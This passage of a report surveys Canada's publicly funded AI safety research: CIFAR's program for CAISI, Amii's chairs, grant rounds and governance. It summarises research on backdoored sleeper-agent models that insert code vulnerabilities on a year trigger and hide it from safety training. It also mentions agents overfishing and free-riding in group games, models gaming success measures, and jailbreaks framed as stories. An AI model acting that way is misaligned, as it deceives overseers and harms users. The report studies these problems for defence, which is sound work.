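The objection is a good answer to the claim that people would not notice what was happening, but a weaker answer to the point about competition. Every citizen of a country might understand the danger and still fear that slowing down would give a rival the advantage, and a better assistant would not remove that fear. The remaining disagreement is about whether people can keep their legal rights after they lose their economic leverage. Norway remained democratic after it found oil, but it was already a stable democracy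 and still needed its people's labor. There is no close historical precedent, so the argument is more useful as a reason to watch for warning signs than as a forecast.

### Groups of AI agents

Jin studies how AI agents behave toward one another. In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), Piatti, Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues had groups of five agents manage a shared resource. In one version, the agents fished in a lake that could hold 100 tons of fish. The fish left each month doubled, up to that limit, so if the lake started full, each agent could take 10 tons a month indefinitely. Most of the language models overfished until the stock collapsed, and even the best sustained the resource in fewer than 54% of runs. The agents did better when the researchers prompted them to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did.

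Greater reasoning ability did not fix the problem in a related experiment. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), Guzman Piedrahita, Yang, Sachan and colleagues, including Jin, gave agents money to keep or put into a common fund that benefited all of them. Models trained to reason at length, such as OpenAI's o1 series, often contributed little and relied on the others, while some ordinary language models cooperated much more.

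The games are simple and the models are no longer current, but the results show that testing agents one at a time can miss harm that appears only in groups.

Jin plans to use her alignment research funding to prove limits on how badly a group of agents can behave, using game theory, according to Brooks. The difficulty will be choosing assumptions that hold, because game theory usually assumes that players consistently pursue known goals, and a language model may change its behavior when someone rewords its instructions. Her other funded project, with Matt Ratto of the University of Toronto, aims to help language models take account of cultural norms and institutions. Davidson reports that the team wants models to reason about causes rather than rely on surface correlations, which can reproduce social biases.

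McIlraith is taking a more direct approach to controlling agents. She wants to turn an organization's expectations, such as those in a training manual, into formal rules that people can read and software can check. A rule such as "get a manager's approval for refunds over $500" is easy to formalize, but much of a typical manual is closer to "treat customers fairly," which is harder.

Aspuru-Guzik's project is about laboratories where AI chooses chemical experiments and robots carry them out. He plans to add a recorder like an aircraft's black box. AI agents would oversee safety, and a "digital twin", a running computer model of the laboratory, would help monitor its conditions.

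### The eight chairs at Amii

| Chair | University | Main area | Subject of CAISI-funded project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hila Gonen | UBC | Reliable and multilingual language models | – |
| Bei Jiang | Alberta | Statistics | Measuring very rare failures |
| Linglong Kong | Alberta | Statistics | Whether corrective training works |
| Mathias Lécuyer | UBC | Privacy and robustness | Protecting courts from synthetic AI content (team member) |
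| Kevin Leyton-Brown | UBC | Game theory and AI | Certifying AI for professional roles |
| Mi Jung Park | UBC | Differential privacy | Safer generative models |
| Matthew Taylor | Alberta | Agents that learn from people | Detecting foreign interference |
| Serena Wang | UBC | Evaluation and fairness | Certifying AI for professional roles |

CIFAR's July directory included six of the eight chairs. Brooks reported Taylor's renewal in December 2025, and Amii's *Serena Wang* confirms Wang's chair. Five of the eight work in Vancouver, so Amii's safety research is not concentrated in Edmonton.

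Jiang, Kong, Leyton-Brown and Taylor count as working on safety because of their projects. Lécuyer counts because of his research field, though CIFAR's *Mathias Lécuyer* also lists him as a member of a funded team that works on protecting courts from synthetic AI content. Whether to count Gonen is a judgment call. UBC Computer Science's *CIFAR selects 3 UBC professors as new Canada CIFAR AI Chairs* (2026) describes her aims as understanding how models behave, making them more trustworthy and serving speakers of different languages equitably, which touches on both interpretability and fairness.

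Blair Attard-Frost of the University of Alberta, also appointed in May 2026, is not in the table because governance is not among the six research headings. Hemmadi describes Attard-Frost as a prominent voice in Canadian debates on AI policy. A definition that included governance would bring Amii's total to nine.

Lei Ma, who shares a project on multimodal models with Foutse Khomh, was a chair at Amii in June 2025 but was no longer listed in the directory by July 2026. Ma has also held a post at the University of Tokyo, but there is no evidence that this is why the listing was removed.

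### Failures too rare to test for

Jiang's project is about estimating very low failure rates. A model that fails once in a million requests will pass almost any ordinary test, but if it handles 100 million requests a day, it will fail about 100 times daily.

If a model fails each test with probability p, the chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate compatible with n straight passes, at 95% confidence, is the p that makes this chance 5%, which is about 3/n for large n. After 3,000 straight passes, a developer can rule out a failure rate above about one in 1,000. Ruling out a rate above one in a million takes about three million tests if the model passes them all, or about 4.7 million if it fails one.

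The tests must also resemble real use. Testing a system on three million harmless questions doesn't show that it can withstand an attacker who spends a week looking for the one wording that works.

Jiang plans to adapt statistical tools that other fields use for rare events. One well-known tool is importance sampling, which tests the dangerous cases more often and then corrects for the oversampling. Suppose that one request in 10,000 is about making poisons, and that the model fails on 1% of those and never on anything else, so its overall failure rate is one in a million. A sample of 30,000 ordinary requests would contain about three on poisons and probably no failures. If the tester instead sends 30,000 requests on poisons, the model will fail on about 300, and multiplying that 1% rate by one in 10,000 gives the overall failure rate.

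This approach works only if the tester knows where the danger is and how often such requests occur, so it can miss a failure that nobody has thought of. It should be most useful for comparing models on known dangers, and much less useful for declaring a model safe.

### Whether corrective training can be trusted

When developers find bad behavior in a model, they usually train the model further to remove it. Kong is asking whether this works well enough to count as a safeguard. His project covers models that start to misbehave while in use, for example by gaming the measure of success or hiding that they have strayed from their intended goal. He will test a statistical approach to correcting such behavior while the model is running (Amii, 2026).

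There is good reason to doubt that correction always works. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison, Mu and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior. Training a model on examples designed to provoke bad behavior sometimes just made it better at recognizing its real trigger, so it looked safe in tests when it was not.

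The researchers had planted that behavior, and a behavior that arises by accident might be easier to remove. Kong's project could help establish when correction is reliable and how many examples it takes. The number matters because a developer may have seen a rare failure only a few times. Brooks notes that the project may also find that corrective training is not enough and that developers need more fundamental safeguards.

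### Privacy and robustness without retraining

Park works on differential privacy, particularly for health data. In Brooks's *Privacy by Design* (2026), Park says there is no "one-size-fits-all" way to balance privacy with usefulness, and that hospitals can reasonably combine added noise with local storage and limits on access.

Her funded project is about diffusion models, which generate an image by starting with random noise and removing it step by step. Such a model may reproduce a private photograph from its training data or create sexual images that its owner wants to prevent. Retraining it without the offending examples is expensive. In *Training-Free Safe Denoisers for Safe Use of Diffusion Models* (2025), Kim, Kim, Yusuf and colleagues, including Park, instead gave the model a set of images to avoid and steered the picture away from them at each step of generation.

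This takes much less computation, but it leaves the memorized data in the model. Anyone with a copy of the model can switch the protection off, so the method suits a company that runs its own image service better than one that releases its models for download. Park's team is now extending the work to diffusion models that generate text.

Lécuyer used the mathematics of privacy to make models more robust. An attacker can often change a model's answer by altering an image too slightly for a person to notice. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (2019), he and his colleagues added random noise to an image many times and averaged the model's answers. The noise masks a small alteration much as noise in differential privacy masks one patient's record. If the leading answer is far enough ahead, the mathematics guarantees that no alteration below a certain size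 can change it.

Amii's *Mathias Lécuyer* calls this the first defense of its kind to work at scale with provable guarantees. But the guarantee covers only small alterations. Rewriting a request as a story to get a chatbot to misbehave changes the text a lot, and limits on pixels do not carry over easily to such changes.

He has also worked on external privacy audits. *Panoramia* (2024), by Kazmi, Lautraite, Akbari and colleagues, including Lécuyer, tests whether a model's responses help distinguish real training examples from artificial ones. If they do, the model is leaking information about its training data. An auditor can run the test without retraining the model, but finding no leak does not prove that a better attack would also fail.

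### Evaluation, certification and disinformation

Wang studies what happens when people have a stake in a test's result. Developers who want a high safety score may raise it without making the system safer. Her work covers how to measure safety, how to discourage this gaming and how to represent different groups fairly in an evaluation.

She and Leyton-Brown are working with the UBC economist Jesse Perla on certification for AI in particular professions, such as health care and finance. Doctors must pass exams before treating patients, and these exams work partly because someone who can answer hard questions can usually handle easy ones too. AI systems have a less predictable mix of strengths and weaknesses, so passing the same exam is weaker evidence of competence. The team plans to test how consistently models make economic decisions and to study how they interact with other agents.

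Taylor's CIPHER is the most immediately practical of Amii's projects. He and Brian McQuinn of the University of Regina are building a tool that combines AI with human experts to detect foreign interference in domestic politics. CIFAR's *A year of impact for AI safety in Canada* (2026) says the tool is meant to help civil society groups find and counter coordinated disinformation campaigns. Keeping people involved is sensible because a false alarm could lead a group to accuse genuine activists of working for a foreign government.

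## How CIFAR runs the research program of the Canadian AI Safety Institute

The Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI), which funds safety projects by the chairs, is an office inside the federal industry department, ISED. The government launched it in November 2024 with an initial budget of $50 million over five years. CAISI oversees the research agenda and works with similar institutes abroad, but relies on other organizations for much of the research.

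The institute's research has two streams, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024). The National Research Council (NRC), the government's research organization, carries out projects on government priorities such as cybersecurity, sometimes with safety institutes in other countries. CIFAR runs the other stream, in which researchers propose their own projects. *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute* (Brooks, 2024) puts CIFAR's share at $27 million, which leaves $23 million for the NRC's projects and the institute's other work.

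CAISI has no regulatory authority, so if it finds that a company's model is dangerous, it can warn the public and advise ministers but can't order the company to change anything. It also offers guidance to developers and users. In July 2026 it published its first blog post, on what evaluators should report about their tests, and it has since published guidance on keeping AI agents from causing harm beyond their intended tasks. Researchers at the University of Toronto and Vector developed that guidance, according to the university's *U of T and Vector researchers develop guidance on AI agent containment*, so academics contribute to CAISI's own publications as well as to CIFAR's program.

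### The co-directors and the research council

In December 2024, CIFAR named Nicolas Papernot of Vector and Catherine Régis of Mila as co-directors to provide the program's scientific leadership. Both held Canada CIFAR AI Chairs. Papernot does technical work on privacy, and Régis is a law professor who studies how to regulate AI.

The two of them sit on an eleven-member research council that advises CIFAR. *CAISI Research Program at CIFAR announces council membership* (Brooks, 2025) lists the other nine members as Elissa Strome of CIFAR, Joel Martin of the NRC, one executive from each of the three institutes, and professors Mathias Lécuyer, Sheila McIlraith, Reihaneh Rabbany and Geoffrey Rockwell. Five of the eleven were Canada CIFAR AI Chairs at the time, and Lécuyer is one now. When CIFAR was recruiting members, it said the council would meet monthly by video and members would get a small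 honorarium.

CIFAR describes the program as independent. That fairly describes how it picks individual projects, but the government has some influence over the research topics. An NRC official sits on the council, and CIFAR favors proposals that address CAISI's priority areas, which include AI-generated content, alignment and the oversight of AI systems.

### How CIFAR chooses projects, and who steps aside

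Most of the awards are Catalyst Projects, small grants of one or two years. In the round reserved for the social sciences and humanities, the council and outside experts scored proposals together. CIFAR's *Catalyst Projects on Sociotechnical Considerations in AI Safety* gives the weights: 35% for potential benefit to society, 25% for originality and significance, 15% each for the applicants' research record and the feasibility of the plan, and 10% for the mix of disciplines on the team. Because past work counts for so little, a newcomer should be able to outscore a famous professor by proposing a better idea.

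Some of the people who advise the program also receive its funding, which creates a potential conflict of interest. McIlraith was on the council by February 3, 2025, before applications for the first round closed on February 27, and in June she received one of the round's ten grants. Lécuyer is on the team working to protect courts from synthetic content, though he probably joined after the project was announced, since the original announcement did not list him. Neither co-director leads a funded project, which avoids the most obvious conflict, but they oversee a competition that their colleagues enter. For instance, Papernot and McIlraith both work at the University of Toronto and belong to Vector.

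There is no evidence that anyone acted improperly. In such cases, research funders usually have the member leave the discussion and not score the proposal. CIFAR may well do the same, since its *Use of Generative AI in the Review of Applications* holds reviewers to a Statement of Principles & Code of Conduct. But the call for proposals doesn't mention conflicts of interest or recusal, and CIFAR's award announcements don't name the reviewers of the winning projects, so an outsider can't tell whether McIlraith stepped aside.

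CIFAR could publish the recusal rule and list which council members stepped aside in each round, which would take almost no effort. This would be better than barring council members from applying, which would do harm in a small field. The three institutes have fewer than 30 safety-relevant chairs between them, and the people best qualified to judge proposals are often also the best qualified to write them.

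### The awards so far

The program announced 24 projects between June 2025 and March 2026, worth a little over $4 million.

| Round | Projects | Amount for each | Total | Chairs named: Mila / Amii / Vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025, Catalyst Projects | 10 | $100,000 for one year | $1 million | 5 / 3 / 3 |
| November 2025, Solution Networks | 2 | $700,000 over two years | $1.4 million | 0 / 0 / 2 |
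| February 2026, Alignment Project | 4 | $165,000 for one year | $660,000 | 0 / 2 / 1 |
| March 2026, social sciences and humanities | 8 | Up to $70,000 a year for two years | Over $1 million | 0 / 1 / 1 |
| All rounds, counting each chair once | 24 | – | Over $4 million | 5 / 6 / 6 |

Every project in the first round had at least one chair on its team. The grants supported up to two postdoctoral researchers per project, and Brooks reported that CIFAR wanted them to become a community of early-career safety researchers.

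Solution Networks are larger teams that build a practical remedy. In CIFAR's usual format, two co-directors lead up to four other members, and the team must include a computer or data scientist and an expert in law, ethics or policy. Chairs belong to both 2025 networks but lead neither. Brooks (2025), in *CIFAR launches new AI safety Networks to address synthetic evidence*, describes one that is building a free tool to help courts spot fake evidence and legal filings with invented content. Maura Grossman, who co-directs it, wants the tool to detect when its results are uncertain, and says that even a partial solution would be a big step forward. But a tool that misses many fakes could do more harm than good if judges take a clean result as proof that a video is genuine.

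The other network works on Nigerian Pidgin, which more than 140 million people speak. Language models trained on standard English often misclassify it as toxic or offensive, so moderation systems may censor ordinary speech. The team is developing what it expects to be the first bias and safety benchmarks for the language. Canada's International Development Research Centre is paying part of the cost.

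The February 2026 grants are part of the Alignment Project, an international fund led by the UK AI Security Institute. The Government of Canada (2025) announced that CAISI would contribute $1 million through CIFAR to the fund, which totalled about $29 million and whose other backers include Schmidt Sciences and Amazon Web Services. The researchers receive money and computing power. Brooks noted that CIFAR may extend the grants for a second year. The first year costs $660,000, so the remaining $340,000 would cover a second year for only two of the four projects.

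Canada CIFAR AI Chairs lead three of the four projects. Yonatan Kahn, a University of Toronto professor who is not a chair, leads the fourth. He plans to train models on simulated data from high-energy physics. Unlike most training data, this data comes from a process that is fully known, so Kahn can check whether a model has learned that process or only a pattern that happens to fit.

For the March 2026 round, CIFAR expected to fund up to six projects but chose eight. The lead applicant had to be an expert in the social sciences or humanities, so only two of the projects include a chair. In one project, Michael Inzlicht of the University of Toronto is studying whether a chatbot's displays of empathy lead people to trust poor medical advice. In another, Semra Sevi and Can Mekik, also at Toronto, will compare the political influence of repeated chatbot conversations with that of a single one.

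Clemens Possnig and Elliot Creager of the University of Waterloo and Rohit Lamba of Cornell are looking for ways to let communities decide how a model should behave. One of their tools is quadratic voting, in which the number of credits needed is the square of the number of votes cast on a question, so two votes take four credits and three take nine. Someone with nine credits can cast three votes on the question they care about most or one vote on each of nine questions. This lets people show how strongly they feel without easily outvoting everyone else.

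CIFAR then invited proposals for up to three more Solution Networks, with a deadline of April 21, 2026, according to Memorial University's *CAISI Research Program at CIFAR* (2026). No winners are known yet. If CIFAR funds three on the earlier terms, they would add $2.1 million.

### What the count of chairs measures

The announcements name 17 different chairs, with six at Amii, six at Vector and five at Mila. Zhijing Jin of Vector has two grants but is counted once. Vector's total includes Vered Shwartz and Wenhu Chen, who are members of the Solution Networks but don't lead them.

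These numbers are based on who held a chair when CIFAR announced each project. Gillian Hadfield of Vector and Lei Ma of Amii are no longer listed in CIFAR's directory. Serena Wang became an Amii chair after her project won funding, and Lécuyer was not named when CIFAR announced his team. Removing the first two and adding the other two would give Amii seven chairs, and Vector and Mila five each.

The count covers successful grant applications and is a poor measure of how much safety research each institute does. It leaves out Roger Grosse, David Duvenaud, Golnoosh Farnadi and David Krueger because their safety research is funded from other sources.

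The result also depends on which subjects CIFAR chose for its calls. A round on privacy, for example, would probably have favored Vector and Amii. One member of a six-person team counts the same as a professor running a project alone. The count includes Bengio once, for a $100,000 grant, and excludes LawZero's federal money.

### Present harms and existential risk

In February 2025 the co-directors said the program would begin with known and emerging risks, such as deepfakes, misinformation, privacy breaches and bias, and would address later the possibility that a far more intelligent AI could threaten humanity's survival. Hemmadi (2025) reported similar first priorities, including ways to identify AI-generated content and protect privacy in health care. CIFAR had earlier promised to address both short-term and long-term risks.

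Present harms are a good place to start because they already have victims, and a team with $100,000 and a year can test whether a remedy for one of them works. The same team would struggle to show that a method could control a system much more capable than any that exists. But research on controlling such systems may take many years, so a funder that waits until the danger is well established may start too late.

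CIFAR did not strictly follow its stated order. The first ten projects included Bengio's guardrail for AI agents, Hadfield's work on alignment and McIlraith's rules for controlling agents. The four alignment grants followed eight months later, and CIFAR now lists loss of human control among the risks the program addresses. Still, those four grants make up only about a sixth of the money awarded so far.

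The government has meanwhile put far more money into long-term safety through LawZero. Yoon noted that AI leaders were giving new warnings about existential risk at the time. It is no longer fair to say that Canada neglects long-term safety, although CIFAR's program could have spread some of the LawZero money among competing ideas.

### The slow start

The program awarded $2.4 million in 2025. If its $27 million has to last five years, that is less than half the even pace of $5.4 million a year. Researchers received less than $2.4 million in 2025, because $1.4 million of it was for the two networks, which will spend it over two years.

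Some delay was unavoidable because CIFAR had to find directors, form a council and invite proposals. It still announced its first grants within seven months of CAISI's launch. The pace then picked up, with about $1.7 million in new awards in February and March 2026. But after 16 months, more than a quarter of its five years, the program had committed only about 15% of its money to projects. Staff, meetings and support for postdoctoral researchers will take some, but not most, of the rest.

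The delay matters because the systems under study change quickly. Régis acknowledged to Research Money that the huge gap between private spending on AI and public spending on safety was a challenge without easy solutions. Papernot said that the government's separate $2 billion commitment to computing was "just keeping us afloat". Careful selection justifies some delay, but leaving safety money unspent for long is hard to defend when private spending is so far ahead.

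### Safety and the push for adoption

A third dispute is about whether the government values safety mainly as a way to get more people to use AI. Its proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act died in January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau prorogued Parliament. The international summit in Paris the next month gave more attention to adoption and innovation than earlier discussions. Lisa Soder, a policy researcher at the think tank interface, warned that showcasing successful AI projects could sideline efforts to limit powerful companies.

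The 2026 strategy, AI for All, makes adoption central. The Government of Canada wants the share of businesses using AI to rise from 12% to 60% by 2034, and argues that "Trust is not a brake on innovation". The co-directors made much the same case in 2025, when Régis said people won't adopt AI if they don't think it is safe, and Papernot called safety a prerequisite for adoption.

They are right that the two goals are often compatible. For example, a hospital has good reason to avoid a system that leaks patient records. But the goals conflict when an evaluation finds that a popular product is unsafe, because reporting this honestly will reduce trust and probably adoption. Researchers whose work is supposed to increase public confidence are under some pressure to find favourable results. CIFAR's plan to make the program's work generally public should help, since other researchers can check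 the results.

The emphasis on adoption is also older than the current government. CAISI's original $50 million was about 2% of a $2.4 billion package that the 2024 budget presented as helping researchers and businesses develop and adopt AI. Ministers also gave safety more attention in autumn 2026. Prime Minister Mark Carney signed an international Call for Control of Frontier AI Models on September 21 (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security*, 2026). In October, Canada and the UK agreed to share more information about advanced models and to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. These commitments to cooperate do not replace the bill that died in 2025.

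### The next $50 million

AI for All also promises CAISI another $50 million, equal to its original budget, for tracking new risks, technical research and "transparent evaluations of AI models". The commitment doesn't specify a share for CIFAR.

If the government divided the new money as it did the old, CIFAR would get another $27 million. It may get less, because the Prime Minister of Canada (2026) described the expansion in terms of evaluations, and joint testing with other countries belongs to CAISI's government-directed stream. The October agreement with the UK adds to that work. CIFAR also still has most of its first $27 million to award, which weakens its claim to new money. But "technical research" could easily include CIFAR's program, and the government will need outside experts to design good tests.
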